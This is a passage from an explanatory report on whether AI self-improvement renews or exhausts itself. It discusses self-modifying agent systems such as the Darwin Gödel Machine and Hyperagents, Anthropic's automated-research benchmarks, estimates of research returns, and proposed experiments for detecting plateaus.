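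1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over one run, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The final SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones.

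The experiment also tested whether the agents were getting better at finding improvements. In one comparison, the original agent made every change, even after better coding agents were available. Gains came early, then quickly tapered off. The full system improved more, which suggests that its later agents were better at making improvements as well as at solving test problems.

Zhang and colleagues also point to one version, number 24, that led to a burst of further improvements. This is weak evidence of renewal, because the system is more likely to build on high-scoring agents. A good version therefore tends to have many descendants whether or not it makes new improvements possible.

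The language model stayed the same throughout the run. Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues tested the original agent and the best modified agent with other models. The table shows the share of SWE-bench tasks that each combination solved.

| Language model | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

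The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original agent, but it did clearly better with the modified agent. Improvements to an agent's tools can therefore become more valuable when the model improves, much as some training methods become more valuable with scale. Zhang and colleagues did not continue the search with the newer model, so the table does not show whether it would have found further improvements. They also leave open whether a longer search with the older model would have found more.

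### A direct test of whether the searcher improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the handwritten procedure that turns past results into instructions for its next modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. Its system contains a task agent, which performs tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself.

The researchers first ran the system on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then had the resulting agents improve at a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The table shows how often the best agents' grades matched those of human experts, as a median of five runs.

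| Meta agent at the start | Can it keep changing itself? | Rounds | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 50 | 0% |
| Developed on the first two tasks | No | 50 | 63% |
| Original | Yes | 200 | 61% |
| Developed on the first two tasks | Yes | 200 | 64% |

The first two rows are the best evidence from any of these systems that a searcher learned to search better. Transferring only the meta agent still gave a score of 62%, while transferring only the task agent gave 10%, so the gain came from a better way of making improvements. The meta agent had learned to track scores across versions and to keep notes on what to try next. It once noted that the latest version was accepting 94% of papers, compared with 25% for a version it had earlier judged too harsh, and planned a correction.

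The jump from 0% to 63% is misleading, however. The original task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that fault. The original meta agent searched so poorly that it usually failed to fix it in 50 rounds.

The last two rows show little sign that the gains compound. After 200 rounds, the run with the better starting point was three percentage points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant. The better meta agent reached 63% without changing itself, and only one point more when it was allowed to keep changing itself for four times as many rounds.

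Zhang and colleagues reply that gains naturally get harder near the top of the scale. But the system had not reached the limit of the task, since it raised the score from 67% to 70% when it started from a grader that people had designed. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating progress, and they note that the language model, the tasks and the method of choosing which agents to develop stayed fixed.

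*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that another successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This measures renewal more closely than an agent's own score does, because a modest change can be valuable for the later improvements it leads to. The winning line in the original Darwin Gödel Machine twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate gains would have discarded them.

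### Why a search stops

An agent's gains may level off because it has found every improvement within its reach, or because its search method has stopped finding new ones. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) compares several search systems on the same kernel. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, and HyperAgents tended to level off once their way of choosing and altering programs stopped producing useful candidates. AEvo, the paper's own system, can revise that procedure during the search, and a late revision led to its best result in the first 100 rounds.

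Improvements therefore remained after the other systems had stopped finding them. In the apple-picking model, this means reach, λ, depends on the search procedure as well as the language model. But AEvo's gains were also shrinking. Its kernel took 1,138 processor cycles after 100 rounds and 1,121 after 200, a reduction of only 1.5%.

A search can also stall because its test no longer detects progress. If a model already solves 98 of 100 test problems, even a large improvement will barely change its score. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly trains a model and tracks the gain per unit of added training data. If the smoothed gain stays below a set threshold for several consecutive rounds, the system treats this as a plateau and changes what it measures. It first looks at the model's errors in more detail, then moves to harder problems and finally to related tasks.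 Only a plateau that persisted through all these changes would be good evidence that the system had run out of improvements it could find.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in the post-training (the further training after pre-training) of a 30-billion-parameter model. The automated search detected that its measure of progress had become misleading and changed what it counted as evidence. This goes beyond tuning settings, since a researcher who trusts a bad measure can spend months on changes that do not help.

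In each round of that experiment, eight identical agents started from the same training code. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven explored different directions. The agents kept no memory of earlier rounds, and no round overwrote the original code. This made results easy to compare, but it also prevented the agents from getting better at searching from one round to the next.

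Each trial also took several weeks of training on H200 chips. If the seven exploring agents each ran one trial per round and had autoresearch's success rate of about one in 35, they would need about five rounds to find one improvement. Better guesses therefore matter far more here than in autoresearch, where a trial takes five minutes.

### Newer models on the same task

Anthropic has given the same test to a series of models, which helps show whether stronger models can find more improvements. Each new model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview was achieving about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

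Opus 4 had therefore missed at least another 17-fold speedup, which fits the apple-picking model. A laboratory that judged the supply of improvements by what Opus 4 could find would have greatly underestimated it.

The result is much weaker evidence about the frontier of AI research. Every model started from the same code, which left a great deal of room for improvement, so no model had to improve on code that its predecessor had already optimised. Anthropic warns against treating the speedups as gains in real training, because their size depends heavily on the starting code. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT program, which was already heavily optimised.

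People can also exceed the human figure. Speedrun contestants made their program 14 times as fast in an estimated 350 hours of work. Anthropic's test shows that its models can do in one task what would take a person much longer, but it doesn't show that the models would still be ahead if both worked on it for months.

### Research with a less certain goal

An agent trying to make code faster gets an immediate, reliable score. Anthropic also tried a more open-ended project, in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute.

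The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they did more than tune an existing method. But they spent roughly ten times as many hours as two people work in a week, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This limitation matters most for self-improvement, because a method helps build the next system only if it works at that size.

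In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less specific goals. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the results suggest that carrying out experiments is no longer the hardest part of research for agents.

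Anthropic has also tested whether its models choose good directions. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed the models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

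This test favours the models because it included only human choices that could be improved on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement is improving, as it must in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model for AI to keep up with a growing number of possible experiments. On this evidence, though, it was still well below that of researchers when making good choices.

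### Which improvements agents find, and whether they lead to more

Agents most often find faster code, better settings, overlooked mistakes and more useful tools. They also adapt published ideas to new programs, as autoresearch did in its second round. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results and the agents' work on supervising stronger models go beyond tuning what people have made. But none of these searches has yet produced a method like Muon, which supported many later improvements in the speedrun.

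Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling systems up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work. The argument is a strong reason to expect faster progress in the near term but a weaker reason to expect it to last, because many small improvements depend on a few large ideas. If large ideas arrive no more often, agents that make small improvements faster will run short of them sooner.

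None of these systems has been shown to repeatedly renew its own supply of improvements. The hyperagents come closest. What they learned on two tasks made them better at improving on a third, but that advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the longer runs. Chen and colleagues cite work on "scientific amnesia", in which some systems get better results from one research campaign to the next but don't build up knowledge of how to do research.

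Almost all these experiments also keep the language model fixed. They therefore omit the step that could matter most, in which a laboratory uses the agents' improvements to train a model that is better at finding further ones. AlphaEvolve has contributed to training the Gemini models it runs on, but it reportedly cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Claude may have contributed much more to its successors, since it wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026. But those successors also benefited from more compute and human research, and nobody has measured how much of the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold came from Claude's work.

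## What evidence would tell the views apart

So far, AI agents have mostly made quick gains and then slower ones, which fits all four views. The views differ more clearly in their predictions about what happens next. The table gives the predictions of each view in its pure form, for a single program that people and agents are trying to improve.

| Observation | Improvements open the way to others | Each agent exhausts its reach | Difficulty competes with capability | Software is near its ceiling |
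|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent runs repeatedly, each time from its best result | Gains keep coming | Gains stop | Gains shrink but never stop | Gains shrink to almost nothing |
| A newer model takes over code on which an older one had levelled off | The older model would not have levelled off | A large gain, then a new plateau | Faster progress, which then slows | Almost no gain |
| The same agent continues after a new human discovery | Larger gains than before | Still no gains | Slightly smaller gains than before | Smaller gains than before |
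| Cost of each further 1% | Steady or falling | Soars for agents but not for people | Rises steadily for both | Soars for both |
| Progress with compute held fixed | Continues | A burst with each new model | Speeds up if r is high enough, otherwise slows | Slows to a stop |

If a newer model makes large gains on code where an older one had levelled off, the code still had much room for improvement, and the older model was probably limited by its own abilities. The cost of each further percent of improvement is a weaker guide, because three of the views predict that it rises. It is more useful when people and agents work on the same code, since only Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts that costs will rise sharply for agents while people keep improving the code much as before.

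Several views can be right at once, because a kernel may be near its performance limit while training methods can still improve a lot. If Forethought is right that 6 to 16 factors of ten of improvement remain, the last column will not describe AI software as a whole for years.

### Why existing data cannot decide

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes two reactions to the growing use of AI inside AI companies. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools, and the same facts support both readings.

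One reason is that research effort, compute and the quality of AI models have all grown together, so the return to research depends heavily on what counts as effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort on language models in two ways. When they counted published papers, the whole 90% range for r lay above 1. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute instead, they estimated that compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The natural logarithms of these figures are about 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With compute making up two-thirds of research effort, they give:

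r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Neither measure counts all the work that contributed. The transformer, for example, uses a type of connection between layers that came from research on image recognition. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But both estimates come from years when compute was growing. If AI multiplied the labour while the compute for experiments stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill would divide every estimate by about three, putting them all below 1.

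Even perfect data could mislead if research effort suddenly grew faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r only while growth is steady. At other times, the growth rate of efficiency is still catching up. In the notation of the standard research equation:

yearly change in ln(growth rate of A) = a × growth rate of R − b × growth rate of A

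Suppose that a and b are both 1, so r is 1, and that effort and efficiency are both tripling every year. Effort then starts growing tenfold a year. The ratio immediately falls to 0.48, recovers to 0.74 after six months and reaches 0.90 after a year. Someone who measured it early would wrongly conclude that improvements were running out. The recent hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents could cause a similar error.

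Total progress can also be smooth when it consists of many small jumps, as in the apple-picking model. A visible jump would not distinguish the views either, since a discovery that made many others possible could also cause one.

Failed searches are just as hard to interpret. Suppose an agent runs 300 trials without finding an improvement. If it normally succeeds once in 35 trials, as Karpathy's agent did, the chance of this happening by bad luck is about 1 in 6,000, so the agent has probably used up the improvements it can find. If it succeeds only once in 1,000 trials even when plenty of improvements remain, the chance is 74%, and the failures are almost no evidence that it has run out. Researchers could estimate the agent's success rate by removing known improvements from a program and counting how many it finds again, as long as it has not read about them.

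### Whether a lead grows or fades

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will spread by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. Suppose an AI system turns out slightly more capable than expected. If the number is above 1, this lead grows over later rounds of development, and if it is below 1, the lead fades:

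reproduction number = (recursive gain × operational closure) / frontier hardening

Burtsev measures capability by the fall in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Recursive gain is how much one extra unit of capability could raise the productivity of later research. Operational closure is the share of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. Frontier hardening is how much harder further progress becomes with each extra unit of capability.

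Suppose one unit of capability could raise research productivity by 30%, two-thirds of that gain reaches the next system, and research gets 25% harder. The reproduction number is then 20/25, or 0.8. If the laboratory passed on the whole gain, the number would rise to 1.2 without any change in the model. The laboratory could do this with people still in the process, as long as they test good ideas and put them into use efficiently.

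The reproduction number is closely related to r. In the standard research equation, if research effort grows in proportion to A and nothing is lost on the way, the recursive gain is a and the hardening is b, so the reproduction number is a/b, which is r. Burtsev's version makes it easier to see whether progress is slow because AI contributes little or because its contributions don't reach the next system.

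The speed of progress is a poor guide to the reproduction number. In Burtsev's simplest model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing the number. In one simulation, the number stayed below 1 throughout, but feedback from AI still cut the time to reach a chosen level of capability from 24 years to 21. A number slightly above 1 could also go unnoticed. If improvements take six months to feed back into research, a lead would take at least seven years to double at 1.05, however much effort the laboratory put in, but could double in about ten months at 1.5.

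A laboratory might also miss the effect by looking only at its own work. Suppose each unit of extra progress at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.7 more units there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory would count only the 0.7 units in its own work, although the total across both is 1.1.

A single measurement also wouldn't settle what happens later. In Burtsev's model, hardening rises without limit as a research approach nears the best it can achieve, so the measured value eventually falls to zero. A breakthrough that leaves more room for improvement immediately raises it again. Acceleration could therefore stop and restart several times.

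Burtsev acknowledges that existing evidence does not separate recursive gain, operational closure and hardening, and the values in the simulations are only illustrative. A laboratory could randomly give some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much each team contributed to the next system. This would estimate recursive gain and operational closure together. To separate them, the laboratory would also need to record which useful ideas from AI never reached that system. It could estimate hardening by running one unchanged agent on successive versions of the same program. But if the agent were near the limit of its ability, the program would look harder to improve than people would find it.

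### The experiments and data that researchers want

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data and would now learn more from experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much their discoveries depend on compute. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Finally, they propose measuring how much progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since done for small models.

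Ho and Whitfill doubt that such experiments would settle the question. Only a few companies can afford tests at the scale of leading models, and a bad model of research could still lead people to misread the results. One reader replied that studying what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as a limited ability to learn on the job, would be better. That could help predict when AI will take over research, but it would not show whether improvements would then run out.

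Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for data that most of them could already collect. They want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside them, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how spending is divided among staff, experiments, data and running AI for research. They found no public figures for the cost of running AI for research. They also ask for estimates of efficiency at several scales of training, which would help show whether algorithms improve without more compute.

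In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. The paper suggests a randomised trial of the productivity gains from better models. It also suggests comparing how much further progress laboratories make on real training problems as they spend more on agents, people or teams of both. This comparison bears most directly on the exhaustion view. If progress levelled off with agents alone but continued with mixed teams, people would be supplying something that more agents could not replace.

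Whitfill and Wu's data did not settle whether thinking can replace experiments. To find out, the paper proposes randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute, and suggests using AI labour to reduce the cost. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers might not be precise enough. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, with equal weight on labour and compute, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. Few managers could reliably tell these apart. A much larger increase in staff would separate the two cases clearly, but few managers have seen one.

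### Predicting a plateau from early results

AI researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how well larger runs will perform. In the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early results to predict when self-improvement will level off and how capable the system will be by then. They do not propose a formula. They also ask how far a fixed model can get through search alone, and how much AI would have to help with research to make up for research getting harder.

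A reliable formula would be hard to find because a search that will plateau can start out almost the same as one that won't. The table compares two invented curves for an agent's total gain after n runs. One is 10 × (1 − e^(−n/10)), which never exceeds 10%. The other is 10 × ln(1 + n/10), which grows without limit.

| Runs | Total gain with a plateau (%) | Total gain without a plateau (%) |
|---|---|---|
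| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 17.9 |

After five runs, the curves differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, which chance variation could easily hide. Researchers would need to follow many searches well past the point where gains slow before they could trust predictions from early results. Even then, a new type of model might follow a different curve. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes fail even for ordinary training.

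### Restarting an agent that has levelled off

A more direct test of renewal would be to give a new human discovery to an agent whose progress has levelled off and see whether the agent starts finding improvements again. The following design is an illustration, not a published proposal.

1. Run an agent repeatedly on a training program, each time from its best result, until several runs in a row find no real improvement.
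2. Make three copies of the program and leave one unchanged. To another, add a human discovery, such as a new training method that saves 5% of the training time. In the last, make a control change that also saves 5% but adds no new method, such as replacing a slow routine.
3. Run the same agent many times on each copy with the same budget, and compare the average further gains.

The control change is necessary because any 5% saving could help the agent a little. Such a saving makes the remaining steps a larger share of the total time, and it may change which settings work best. The result would be evidence that the discovery itself opened up new opportunities only if the agent gained more after the discovery than after the control change.

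The table shows some possible results, with invented numbers.

| Further gain on the unchanged copy | After the control change | After the discovery | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% | The discovery gave the agent new improvements to find |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | The agent has exhausted its reach, or the program is near its ceiling |
| 0% | 3% | 3% | Any change lets the agent gain by adjusting settings |
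| 3% | 3% | 3% | The agent had not really levelled off |

If the agent fails to improve any of the three copies, the next step is to run a more capable model on the unchanged copy. If that model finds improvements, the first agent had run out of improvements it was able to find. If it finds nothing either, the program may have little room left for improvement, but both models could also be missing the same opportunities. If the agent improves all three copies but gains less with each run, that would fit the view that research simply gets harder.

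A clear sign of renewal would still not show that progress can sustain itself. Suppose a 5% discovery leads to further gains totaling 3%, and each of those gains leads to others at the same rate. The multiplication factor is then only 0.375, so the 5% gain leads to about 1.9%, then 0.7%, and so on. Researchers should also repeat the test with discoveries made by agents, because if only human discoveries restart the search, agents would still depend on people for new opportunities.

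The discovery might also help the agent by showing it where to look, without making any new improvements possible. To check this, researchers could apply the improvements the agent finds afterward to the unchanged copy. If an improvement works there, it was already possible before the discovery and the agent had missed it. Improvements that work only alongside the discovery are better evidence of renewal.

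The choice of discovery could bias the result too. If researchers chose Muon because they knew that many improvements had followed it, they would probably find renewal. The agent might also remember those improvements from its training data. It would be better to choose several unpublished discoveries at random, before anyone knows what they lead to. Their inventors should finish refining them first, so that the agent gets no credit for removing overhead that the discovery itself added. Muon, for example, added overhead that contestants later removed.

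Random variation between runs would make the test expensive. If gains typically vary by one percentage point, researchers would need about 16 runs on each copy for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. At $10,000 a run, the maximum in METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, testing one discovery would cost up to $480,000. A large laboratory could afford this for several discoveries on a small model, but not for pre-training methods that it can test only at full scale.
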